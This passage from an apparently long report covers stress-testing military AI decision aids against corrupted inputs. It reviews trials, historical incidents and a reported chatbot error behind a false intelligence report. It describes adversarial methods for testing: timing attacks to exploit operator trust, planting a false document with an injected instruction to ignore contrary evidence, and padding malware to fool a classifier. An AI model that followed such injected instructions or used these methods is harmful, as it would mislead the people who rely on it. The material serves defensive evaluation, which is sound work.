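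The corresponding figure for the best software tools was 97%, but Collins repeats it as though it applied to all of them. Henley does not explain who judged the plans or how many they judged. The figure also describes only what the software proposed, and a buyer needs to know what the crew decided after seeing the proposals.

The series continued in 2026. In May, a combined trial called MASH brought together tools from earlier rounds and included Space Force personnel (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Ohlund announced that decisions were much faster while his team was still analysing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). In a later two-week trial, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew, and researchers collected data on the operators' workload (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances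 AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*).

### What the DASH speeds leave untested

Neither Henley's account of DASH 3 nor The War Zone's account of DASH 2 mentions a deliberately corrupted input. The closest thing was in DASH 3, where staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand because the simulator could not fully model the weather. These made the problem harder, but they were accurate reports about the simulated world. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, but that observation covers only what the software invented when its inputs were correct.

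A plan can be tactically valid and still rest on a false report. If a friendly jet appears in the data as a missile, the software may choose the right weapon and range to shoot it down. Every option it offers will contain the same mistake, so offering ten options instead of three does not protect the commander from it.

Faster planning could make such mistakes more or less likely. Cutting a 19-minute job to one minute leaves 18 minutes in which a crew could check the inputs. But people who build a plan by hand look at the underlying reports as they go and might notice that one is odd, whereas a crew that receives a finished plan may never open them. The crew may also act before a correction arrives.

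The Air Force's DASH experiments could test fairly cheaply whether the software makes crews more or less likely to accept a plan based on a false report. Each scenario would run four times, with clean and then corrupted inputs, both with the software and without it. A different crew would have to take each version, since a crew that had already seen the scenario would know the answer. The Air Force could then report how often crews accepted the flawed plan with and without the software.

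### A simulated operator who loses and regains trust

Operators also change how much they rely on an aid as they gain experience with it, and an enemy could exploit this. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated this process. They used no human operators and chose the numbers themselves, so the results follow from their assumptions and don't measure how often people behave this way.

In the model, a person handles ten tasks in a row with an AI model's help. He has a reliance score, and if it is at or above a threshold he uses the model's answer. Otherwise he uses his own. Leaving aside other influences such as self-confidence, the score changes after each task as follows:

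new reliance = α × old reliance + (1 − α) × latest performance score

In the main simulation, α is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and reliance starts at 0.8. If an attack leads the person to score the model's performance at 0.3, his reliance falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, which is just enough for him to keep using the model. A second score of 0.3 lowers his reliance to 0.62, and he switches to his own judgement.

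The operator is right 90% of the time and the model 80%. The researchers found that two attacks in ten tasks did the most damage, and further attacks added nothing or helped the defender. To see why, suppose in a simplified version that one successful attack makes the operator rely on himself for the next three tasks. He then trusts the model again, unless he has seen another attack in the meantime.

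| Tasks attacked | Calculation | Expected wrong decisions in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.2 | 2.0 |
| First | 1 + 3 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Last | 9 × 0.2 + 1 | 2.8 |
| Last two | 8 × 0.2 + 1 + 0.1 | 2.7 |
| First and last | 1 + 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 1 | 3.3 |
| All ten | 1 + 9 × 0.1 | 1.9 |

Results are slightly better when every task is attacked than when none is, because constant attacks drive the operator to rely on his own better judgement. A second attack straight after the first is wasted. The most damaging pattern in the table gives the operator enough time to regain his trust before the second attack, so a trial that corrupts every input in one block would test him against an enemy who times attacks badly.

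Fan and colleagues then varied the accuracy of the model and of the person from 20% to 80%, and the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The damage fell when either the model or the person was more accurate, and the person's accuracy mattered more. A higher threshold also reduced the damage, because the person checked more often.

But a high threshold leads to more errors when the model is more accurate than the operator. If the model is right 90% of the time and the operator 70%, an operator who never relies on the model makes three times as many errors in peacetime as one who always follows it. Setting the threshold therefore requires an estimate of operators' unaided accuracy, which a trial can measure by including a group that works without the model.

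### When human review is not an independent check

Fan and colleagues assume that an attack cannot mislead the person and that the person's errors are independent of the model's. Those assumptions are reasonable for a sticker that fools a camera but not a driver. They fail when the operator and the model receive the same corrupted report.

If the enemy in the last row of the table has corrupted a source that the operator also uses, the operator might be right only 30% of the time. The expected number of wrong decisions would then rise from 1.9 to 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. The operator would still distrust the model after the first attack, but his own judgement would usually be wrong.

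On the warship, an operator who doubts the aid's "hostile" label may check the IFF display himself. He sees the same lack of reply that the aid detected and becomes more confident, although he has learned nothing new. If the aid uses a language model that tends to agree with its users, it may also be repeating his own mistaken entry.

A single wrong-acceptance rate can hide the effect of reviewers relying on the same source as the aid. Suppose an aid makes 100 wrong recommendations, and the reviewers are equally diligent in each of three cases. If they have separate evidence and accept 20% of the wrong recommendations, 20 errors get through. If 50 of the errors come from a source the reviewers also rely on, and they accept 90% of those and 20% of the rest, 55 get through (45 + 10). If an enemy attacks the shared source and causes all 100 errors, 90 get through.

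Adding a second reviewer helps little if both reviewers look at the same screen. If two people each accept 20% of wrong recommendations and judge independently, they would both accept only 4% of them. If both rely on the same corrupted source, they could both accept close to 90%.

The aircraft experiments tested human review under unusually good conditions. The picture was genuine and only the advice was wrong. Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. In a real system, the picture might be false too, and the recommendation might be the first thing the operator sees. A trial of corrupted sensors therefore has to feed the false data to both the operator's display and the aid. It also has to record separately the cases where the operator had another source that could have exposed the false data.

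### Training, displayed confidence and time pressure

**Training.** Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training may explain why cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians. The result fits that explanation but does not establish it, because the study did not randomly assign people to West Point. The cadets also got 77% of the practice pictures right, against 52% for the civilians, and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. In the adjusted comparison, neither practice scores nor AI background clearly predicted who would accept wrong advice, so another difference between the groups may have mattered.

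Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI followed the algorithm most readily. If a one-day course moves novices to that level, it could make them more trusting without improving their judgement. The study compared different people and did not train anyone, so a buyer would have to test operators before and after the course to find out whether this happens.

**Displayed confidence.** Neither aircraft experiment showed participants a probability for each identification. The closest test was the description of the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases with a tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in training, while the matched civilians hardly reacted to the difference. (The same paper's summary table gives overall rates of switching about twice as high as those in its text, so the ratio is safer to use than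 the percentages.)

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be sensible in ordinary life, but in this experiment the researchers set the label and the correctness of the advice separately, so the label did not help anyone tell good advice from bad. Similarly, the test record of a fielded aid still looks excellent after one of its sources is corrupted. A display of uncertainty is useful only if it reflects the current state of the sources.

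Explaining an AI system's output may not prevent misplaced trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

**Time pressure.** Studies that Fan and colleagues review suggest that people under tight deadlines tend to follow an AI's answer, while those with more time can check it and become more accurate. In the nine-country experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on the algorithm's advice in the harder rounds. But difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder rounds always came last, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

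A buyer can test whether crews accept wrong recommendations because they lack time or because they lack information by giving different crews the same corrupted case with, say, 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes to decide. If crews with ten minutes accept the wrong recommendation far less often than crews with two, they can find the error but need more time than a ship under attack has. If crews still often accept it with ten minutes, they probably lack a source that would reveal the error, and extra time or training is unlikely to help.

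## Failures and deceptions of systems in service

Accidents involve real crews acting on wrong reports, which the operator trials did not. They are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody can rerun the event with, for example, a working transponder. A buyer can still ask which source was wrong and how, what the software and the people did about it, and whether a test before purchase could have exposed the weakness.

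### Vincennes and the Soviet satellite alarm

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded what its radar and identification equipment received. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, compared those recordings with the crew's testimony.

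The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial airway and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. Crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and that it had sent a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

Fogarty's investigation offered a likely explanation for the code. An operator sets a "range gate" to choose which patch of sky the IFF equipment queries. The operator had apparently left it over Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian traffic, after the airliner had moved on. He may then have attributed to the airliner a genuine reply from a military aircraft on the ground, in which case the equipment had worked.

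The reported descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's report cited stress and people unconsciously fitting the data to what they expected. Later analysts suggested confusion over track numbers. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers. The network kept one and discarded the other, which was then reassigned to a distant Navy aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the discarded number would have read a correct altitude, but for the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. This explanation is plausible but unproven.

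Algorithm aversion, Kahn and colleagues' label for the Vincennes case, fits it only loosely because Aegis displayed measurements and did not advise the captain that the aircraft was civilian.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system wrongly reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would hardly start with five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radars showed nothing. The radars could not have detected missiles that early, so this was weak evidence. Russian accounts attribute the false alarm to sunlight reflected off high clouds into the satellite's sensor.

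| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Soviet warning system, 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | The crew's spoken reports | The satellite's infrared sensor |
| Form of corruption | Binary inversion: descending for climbing, military for civilian | Invented objects, which inverted the answer to "is this an attack?" |
| What the system did | Recorded the correct altitude and code | Reported five launches, with high confidence according to Petrov |
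| What the people did | Fired two missiles | Petrov reported a false alarm |
| What a test could have shown | How often a crew in combat checks a spoken altitude against the display | How the sensor responds to sunlit cloud at every season and angle |

The evidence is much stronger for the case Fogarty investigated, because he had recordings. No Soviet inquiry into the other case has become public, and accounts of it rest mainly on interviews with Petrov and the recollections of his commander, Yury Votintsev. People also dispute how close the alarm came to starting a war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from several sources.

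Neither Petrov's decision to distrust his sensors nor the Vincennes crew's failure to trust theirs supports a general rule for operators. Petrov's reasoning would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles, and his single decision is not enough to estimate how often operators are right to reject a warning.

The large screens that Vincennes's commanders watched did not show altitude, so they had to read it from a smaller display. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested changing this when he reviewed the investigation. A buyer's tester could have found the problem with a simulated airliner and one crew member briefed to wrongly call out "descending". Half the crews would see the altitude on the large screens, and the tester would count how many in each group challenged the call.

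The Soviet alarms also show why a tester should feed a system the same false report several times. All five alarms came from one satellite and had one cause, so a fusion rule should not have counted them as five independent reports.

### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot air-defence system classifies radar tracks automatically from features such as speed, height and flight path. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three airmen aboard.

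In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. Patriot's software had classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, as their rules allowed.

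According to the board, several things had gone wrong by then:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
- The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, in a way that may have given its crew no warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified the aircraft.
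- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

The error began with missing data, when the system received no IFF reply from the Tornado. The software then applied broad criteria and classified the friendly aircraft as hostile. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed its flight path and the software would have reclassified it. The crew's fast reaction would have saved them from a real missile, but here it left no time to correct the error.

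In the F/A-18 case, US Central Command found that the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as an Iraqi ballistic missile. The two lost aircraft were therefore misclassified in different ways, so correcting the anti-radiation criteria alone would not have prevented both losses.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace, and that the system relied too heavily on automatic operation. It also reported about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy ballistic missiles.

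Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, although many of those sorties never came within range of a Patriot. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate was no higher, a tester would need about 61,500 friendly flights in a row without an error, which is more than any acceptance test could include. But if the software misclassifies 5% of friendly aircraft that descend steeply towards the battery with their IFF switched off, a test of 100 such flights has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one error.

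John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, has written that earlier tests had revealed problems with misclassified tracks. If so, more testing would have helped little unless somebody had the authority to hold the system back until its makers had fixed the problem.

### Satellite navigation in current wars

A jammer drowns out satellite navigation signals, so the receiver has missing data. A spoofer sends false signals, which can produce a slow, continuous bias like the one that turned the yacht off course in Humphreys's experiment.

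**Guided weapons.** Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% about six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their jamming. At those rates, Ukrainian gunners would have needed an average of about 17 shells per hit, up from 1.4. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that confidential Ukrainian assessments also put the success rate below 10%. Neither source published the underlying data, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from harder targets or mistakes in loading the shells' settings.

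A weapon that loses GPS can fall back on inertial navigation, which calculates position from measured accelerations. If the accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after t seconds is

½ × b × t²

An acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the weapon 4.5 m off after 30 seconds, 18 m after one minute and 72 m after two. Jamming that begins shortly before impact may therefore not prevent a hit, while the same jamming from launch makes the weapon miss. A tester should vary both when the jamming starts and how strong it is.

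Testing before purchase could have measured how far a shell would miss under a given jammer, but it could hardly have predicted what Russian engineers would do in the next six weeks. Buyers therefore have good reason to pay for repeated tests and rapid software changes during a war.

**Ships.** Windward, a ship-tracking company, counted about 970 affected vessels a day in the Gulf region during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. At the start of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, it counted more than 1,100 in 24 hours. Many of them appeared on tracking maps at airports or inland.

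These figures are for disturbed positions, not accidents. In June 2025 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Front Eagle's broadcast position had been wrong two days earlier, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the vessels. A bridge crew can also navigate by radar and by sight. To test whether a ship's software helps the crew, a buyer can feed it a false position and see whether it compares that position with the radar outline of the coast.

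Ukraine uses electronic interference against Russian attack drones. On the night of 25 November 2024, Russia launched 188 of them. Ukraine's air force reported that it shot down 76, lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and saw five fly towards Belarus. Some of the missing drones may have been cheap decoys that ran out of fuel, so these figures may overstate how effective interference was compared with shooting drones down.

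Russia responded to jamming by fitting its drones with better antennas. An antenna with several elements can block signals from the direction of a jammer, and in theory n elements can block n − 1 jammers. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured drones found that the number of elements had risen from four to eight and then to 16. A test result against three jammers, the theoretical limit for four elements, would have been out of date after the first increase.

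### The false report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which relies on anonymous sources.

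An analyst at a special operations command gave a chatbot information about a ship's manifest. The information came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and mixed secret signals intelligence with public material, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

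Officials looked into the intelligence report only just before the planned operation, discovered the chatbot's part in it and called the operation off. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), four of CNN's sources described the plan to intercept the ship, two said an armed boarding party was preparing, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the intelligence "entirely false".

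Many outlets have repeated the story, but they all rely on CNN and so count as a single source. Some have added details. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says the components were going to Iran, but neither The Indian Express nor Report mentions that destination. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

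The Indian Express reports that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's request for comment. Four days after the story appeared, three senior US senators demanded investigations into this and other reported AI failures, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Their demand does not confirm the cause of the error, which still rests on CNN's account.

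On that account, the chatbot was the source that was wrong. Nothing suggests that the manifest was false or that anybody had attacked the system. The chatbot fused the data, and its conclusion then became a source for the commanders. Putting the conclusion into the usual format made matters worse by removing signs that might have prompted a reader to ask where it came from. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had occurred before and the services have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

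A test could have measured how often the chatbot makes this kind of error. The tester would give it several hundred manifests with known contents, including pumps, metals and electronics that have both civilian and nuclear uses. Even a low error rate could be too high when the cargo is so rare. If one ship in 10,000 carried nuclear components, and the chatbot flagged all of those ships but also one in 1,000 of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for each correct one.

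The tester should also follow a few false conclusions through to the finished report. Half of the reports would label the sentences written by a language model and link each to the manifest line that supports it. If officers who received the labelled reports rejected many more of the false conclusions than officers who received unlabelled ones, the label would be worth requiring.

However, an acceptance test covers only a product bought for the task. If the analyst used a general chatbot on his own initiative, no buyer would have tested it on ship manifests. The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that different parts of the government use different AI systems under different rules, and that officials know of no single standard for checking the systems' output.

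Homeland Security News Wire treats the episode as a warning about deliberate attacks, since an enemy could plant false data in public sources that military systems now combine with secret ones. A forged manifest could set off the same chain of events and would be harder to catch, because officials who checked it would find that it supported the report.

### Maven and the 2026 Iran campaign

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon, collects battlefield data and helps commanders choose what to strike. At an exercise in Morocco in 2026, users questioned the data in plain English through Anthropic's language model Claude. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) quotes an officer there as saying that a decision took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target before the artillery fired.

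US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If 20 officers had spent those first 24 hours reviewing the 1,000 targets without a break, each target would have received about 29 minutes of one officer's time. Intelligence officials aim for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave the same 20 officers 72 seconds for each.

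Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is old. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg reported similar figures that February and added that Maven's accuracy could fall below 30% in snow. That would be a clear case of noise degrading a sensor, and buyers can easily include snow in a test. The figures do not mean that 40% of the Iranian targets were wrong, because analysts check what the software finds and the software has changed since. As War on the Rocks points out, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap between Maven and human analysts has closed.

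The gravest known error of the campaign was a strike on an elementary school in Minab on the first day. The New York Times reported in March 2026 that, according to people briefed on a military inquiry's preliminary findings, Central Command officers had drawn up the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base.

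If that account is right, the error came from a database that presented a once-accurate report as current, much as replayed data would. The people who used it did not discover in time that it was out of date. The published account does not attribute the error to Maven or a language model.

Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, named the school strike and the Chinese ship as examples of AI misuse in a letter to President Trump, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They put the number of children killed at 123. But elsewhere in the letter they wrote "if" the military had acted on a chatbot's faulty advice, so even they did not state this as fact. A buyer should record the strike as a failure caused by old data and leave the role of AI open.

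Old data is dangerous with or without AI, but faster targeting increases the chance that a wrong record will lead to harm. If one target record in 1,000 were out of date, about 13 of 13,000 strikes would be based on an outdated record. A tester can copy part of a target database, identify some buildings whose use has changed since their last entry, and add recent images of them. The tester can then measure how often the system warns that a record is old or conflicts with a newer image, and how often it still ranks the building as a target.

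The Pentagon may struggle to find people to run such tests. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. War on the Rocks reports that the operational test office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list after the staff cuts of 2025.

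### Drone boats that stopped

A system can fail its mission even when it fails safely. In May 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats off California that ran on software from the company Anduril. More than a dozen of them rejected their inputs and idled in the water, according to a Wall Street Journal report that November. The boats were designed to stop when the software could not accept a command, but sailors warned in a report that the problems posed a serious risk, including possible loss of life.

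Anduril replied that such difficulties are typical of weapons development, that its engineers were making progress, and that the incidents did not point to fundamental flaws in its technology. Tests exist to find faults, and it is better to find this one off California than in a war. The reply does not establish whether the inputs were wrong. If they were, the boats responded as intended. Otherwise, the check that rejected the inputs was faulty, and the boats stopped needlessly.

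So many boats stopping in one test suggests a shared cause, such as a software setting or command format. An enemy who learned how to trigger the stop could disable the fleet without giving any boat false position data.

An idling boat is also safe only if nothing near it is moving. Reuters reported in August 2025 that in a separate Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into its side and vaulted over it. A buyer therefore needs to specify more than "stops safely". For example, the buyer could require that a boat stop unnecessarily no more than once in 200 hours, warn nearby vessels within five seconds, and accept a simple command to return home even when it has rejected all other commands. A tester could then score safety and mission completion separately.

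### Limits of incident evidence

Armed forces rarely publish enough for an outsider to trace an error to its source. The Navy released Fogarty's report with parts removed, and the Soviet alarm became widely known only after the Soviet Union collapsed. No official account has appeared for the Chinese ship. Secrecy also affects which explanations remain in the public account, because a crew's mistake is easier to discuss openly than a weakness in a radar still in use.

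Incidents become public when people die, somebody leaks, or the story is dramatic. A wrong track that an operator corrects within ten seconds usually leaves no public trace. Suppose a crew corrects 98 of 100 wrong tracks and shoots at the other two. Outsiders would hear only about those two and might conclude that human review never works. The Soviet false alarm creates the opposite bias, because people remember the officer who was right.

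Most incidents also have several causes. The Tornado would probably have survived if its IFF had worked, if Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles had been narrower, or if the Patriot crew had waited a little longer. Counting each incident under one heading, such as "sensor fault" or "human error", therefore gives a false impression of precision, as does claiming that one repair would have prevented a given share of them.

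Finally, nobody publishes a count of the attacks that failed. Ten publicly known successful attempts to spoof ships would mean a success rate of 83% if the enemy made 12 attempts, but 1% if he made 1,000. The Patriot figure of two losses in 41,000 sorties does have a denominator, but it leaves out the times when the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held their fire.

A buyer can collect some of the missing numbers after fielding. The contract could require the system to log every track whose classification changes, every recommendation an operator rejects and every fallback it triggers, along with its hours in use. If the log showed 40 rejected recommendations in 2,000 hours and reviewers later found 30 of them wrong, the force would know that operators had caught 30 errors in that time, a rate it could not get from accident reports. It would still need to check a random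 sample of accepted recommendations to find errors that nobody caught.

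## Choosing threat models and acceptance tests for a deployment

Logs show how a system fails in service, but only after a force has bought it. Before then, the buyer has to choose what to test, because there is no time to test everything. Eight forms of corruption in each of three sources, at ten levels of severity, make 240 cases. At 300 trials per case, that is 72,000 trials, not counting combinations of two or more forms.

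A buyer can reasonably start with common faults and easy attacks that lead to the more harmful kind of error. The table applies this rule to eight deployments. Its entries are judgements, and a buyer who knows more about a particular enemy should change them.

| Deployment | Test first | What an attacker can probably do | Costlier error | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe identification | Missing IFF replies that the software reads as "hostile" (binary inversion) | Jam, listen and transmit, but not enter the network | Calling a friend hostile, except during a missile attack | Label the track "unknown" and show the raw radar data |
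| Navigation and targeting coordinates | Slow continuous bias | Transmit false satellite signals from a distance | Trusting a false position | Inertial navigation, with its growing error on the display |
| Image recognition | Snow, darkness and camouflage | Change the scene, but not the pixels | A false target when choosing strikes, a missed one in surveillance | An analyst with an image from another kind of sensor |
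| Missile warning | Invented objects with one shared cause | Launch decoys or dazzle a sensor | A false alarm if the response is retaliation, a missed missile if it is taking cover | Take cover, but wait for a different kind of sensor before retaliating |
| Fused intelligence | Old reports, and copies of one false report | Plant material in public sources | Acting on a false conclusion | The separate reports, with dates and origins |
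| Language-model staff aids | Injected text and false content | Get a document read, and practise on a public model | A false or incomplete summary that staff pass on | Ordinary search and the original documents |
| Intrusion detection | Compromised computers reported as healthy (binary inversion) | Control part of the network and own a copy of the product | A missed intrusion | Fixed rules that isolate the most important servers |
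| Chemical or baggage screening | Harmless substances that resemble or mask dangerous ones | Choose what reaches the detector | A missed agent or bomb, until false alarms make people ignore the detector | A second test that works differently |

### Why these tests come first

Identification friend or foe (IFF) replies can go missing by accident, and an enemy can jam them cheaply, so one test of missing replies covers both a fault and an attack. Which error is worse depends on the situation. In quiet conditions, a few seconds' delay does little harm, while wrongly shooting down a jet is irreversible. Under missile attack, one missed missile can sink the ship. The buyer therefore needs separate limits for wrongful shootdowns and missed threats.

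Missing replies also need testing together with a wrong list of airborne aircraft, because each source can make up for the other. Suppose an aid labels 1% of friendly aircraft hostile on clean data, 5% when replies are missing and 3% when the list is wrong. If the effects added up, both failures together would give 7%. But if the correct list had kept the aid from mislabelling most of the aircraft without replies, the figure could be 50%, and testing one source at a time would not reveal it.

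**Navigation.** Bias should be tested first, because a receiver usually reports a lost signal but a slow bias may trigger no alarm, as happened on the yacht in the Mediterranean. The combination to test is jamming followed by spoofing, because a receiver that has lost the genuine signal searches for another and may lock onto the false one.

The fallback can inherit the error too. If the reported position drifts by 1 m a second for five minutes before anybody notices, inertial navigation starts 300 m off, however good its accelerometers are, so it should restart from a radar or visual fix. Tests of targeting coordinates should also include database records that were once correct but are now out of date.

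**Image recognition.** Many attacks on image models have been published, but few suit a battlefield. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, studied attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI and found many infeasible in operations, because the attacker would need too much knowledge or an impractical way of delivering the attack. Bad weather and ordinary camouflage are therefore better things to test first. The exception is a model carried over enemy territory by a drone, since an enemy who recovers the drone may be able to extract the model and study it. Snow and decoys are best tested together, because snow can hide the details that distinguish a decoy from a real launcher.

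**Missile warning.** The danger is a false alarm that looks confirmed. If two sensors each give a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and fail independently, both will do so on the same night about once in 2,700 years. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI at system level, uses the worst case, in which two safeguards fail together as often as the more reliable one fails alone. For these sensors, that is about once in 2.7 years. Testers should feed both sensors whatever could plausibly fool both, such as sunlight reflected off clouds. They should also feed a fake launch to one sensor while the other is out of action.

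**Fused intelligence.** More data generally makes these systems more effective, according to Homeland Security News Wire, but it can also bring in more old and duplicated reports. Testing starts with those reports because they can occur without enemy action. The next test uses one false report followed by several rewordings of it.

Scoring is difficult when nobody knows the correct conclusion, which is often the case. For these cases, the US Department of Defense guidebook on AI testing describes metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, adding a second copy of a report should leave the system's confidence unchanged, and moving the report's date back two years should lower it.

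**Staff aids.** Testers should plant two documents together, one containing a false report and the other an instruction to ignore the genuine report that contradicts it. An enemy who can plant one document can also plant a second. If the false report is planted alone, the assistant might still mention the conflict, while the instruction alone would only leave the user without a fact. Together they could produce a summary that is false but consistent.

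**Intrusion detection.** Attackers can often buy the product they want to defeat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a flaw in the anti-virus product Cylance. Anybody with a copy could work out which pieces of text it treated as signs of a harmless file, and add them to a malicious one. The tester should therefore give the red team the product. The test should also combine a real intrusion with a flood of false alarms. If analysts can check 50 alarms a day and the attacker sets off 1,000, they have about a 5% chance of checking the real one.

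**Screening.** Anyone who packs a bag controls what the scanner examines and can try again with a different bag. A chemical detector in the field has to work amid exhaust fumes and smoke every day. Tests should combine a harmless vapour with a small amount of the agent, because a detector that recognises each separately may miss the mixture.

### Consequences beyond one battle

A threat model for one ship leaves out what a government might do after an attack on the ship's software. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (29 September 2026) examines this for the UK Foreign Office. The study concerns strategic stability, which a companion study, RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, defines as a condition in which no state believes that force, such as a first strike, would give it a decisive advantage.

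The project's summary, RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, draws on five scenarios. If allies and adversaries believe a country's AI is easy to corrupt, the country's defence loses credibility, possibly before anyone attacks. Ordinary malfunctions can look like attacks, and those responsible become harder to identify as the tools spread to non-state groups. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, an attack on the conventional forces could accidentally reach the nuclear ones.

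Scenarios show how a crisis could develop, but not how likely it is. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, based on interviews and a workshop, takes a calmer view of some of the same risks. It argues that military AI's weaknesses are similar in kind to existing cyber risks, and that using AI offensively does not in itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, because states respond mainly to the target, the damage and the casualties. But it agrees that fast, opaque systems leave more room for miscalculation, so a buyer can act on that point without resolving the other disagreements.

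Buyers can test whether investigators can tell a fault from an attack. Testers would give the investigators the system's logs from 20 failures, ten caused by faults and ten by attacks, and a few hours to classify them. Somebody who guessed would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. If the investigators do no better than guessing, the logs probably record too little, and ministers might have to respond to an incident without knowing whether it was an attack.

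RAND also recommends recovery plans, fallback options, reviews after serious incidents and more sharing of information with allies. An acceptance test can cover recovery and fallback directly. For the reviews and information sharing, the contract has to let the force share test results and incident logs. According to the RAND companion study, staff must keep the skills to challenge a machine's output and to work when systems degrade. Testers should therefore measure how crews perform with the aid switched off, both at the end of training and after months of using it.

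### A sample acceptance test

Take the shipboard aid again, with a threat model in which the enemy can suppress IFF replies for up to 60 seconds. The commander has about two minutes to decide, so the enemy can remove up to half of the replies from a friendly aircraft. A test could run as follows:

1. Collect two-minute recordings of 300 friendly aircraft and 300 simulated missiles that the vendor has never seen.
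2. Run them all with intact data and record how many the aid identifies correctly.
3. Delete 20% of each friendly aircraft's IFF replies, in one block that ends when the commander has to decide. Repeat with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.
4. Plot the results against the share of missing replies, and add more levels wherever the curve bends sharply.
5. Time how long the aid takes to warn the crew, and how long it takes to recover once the replies return.
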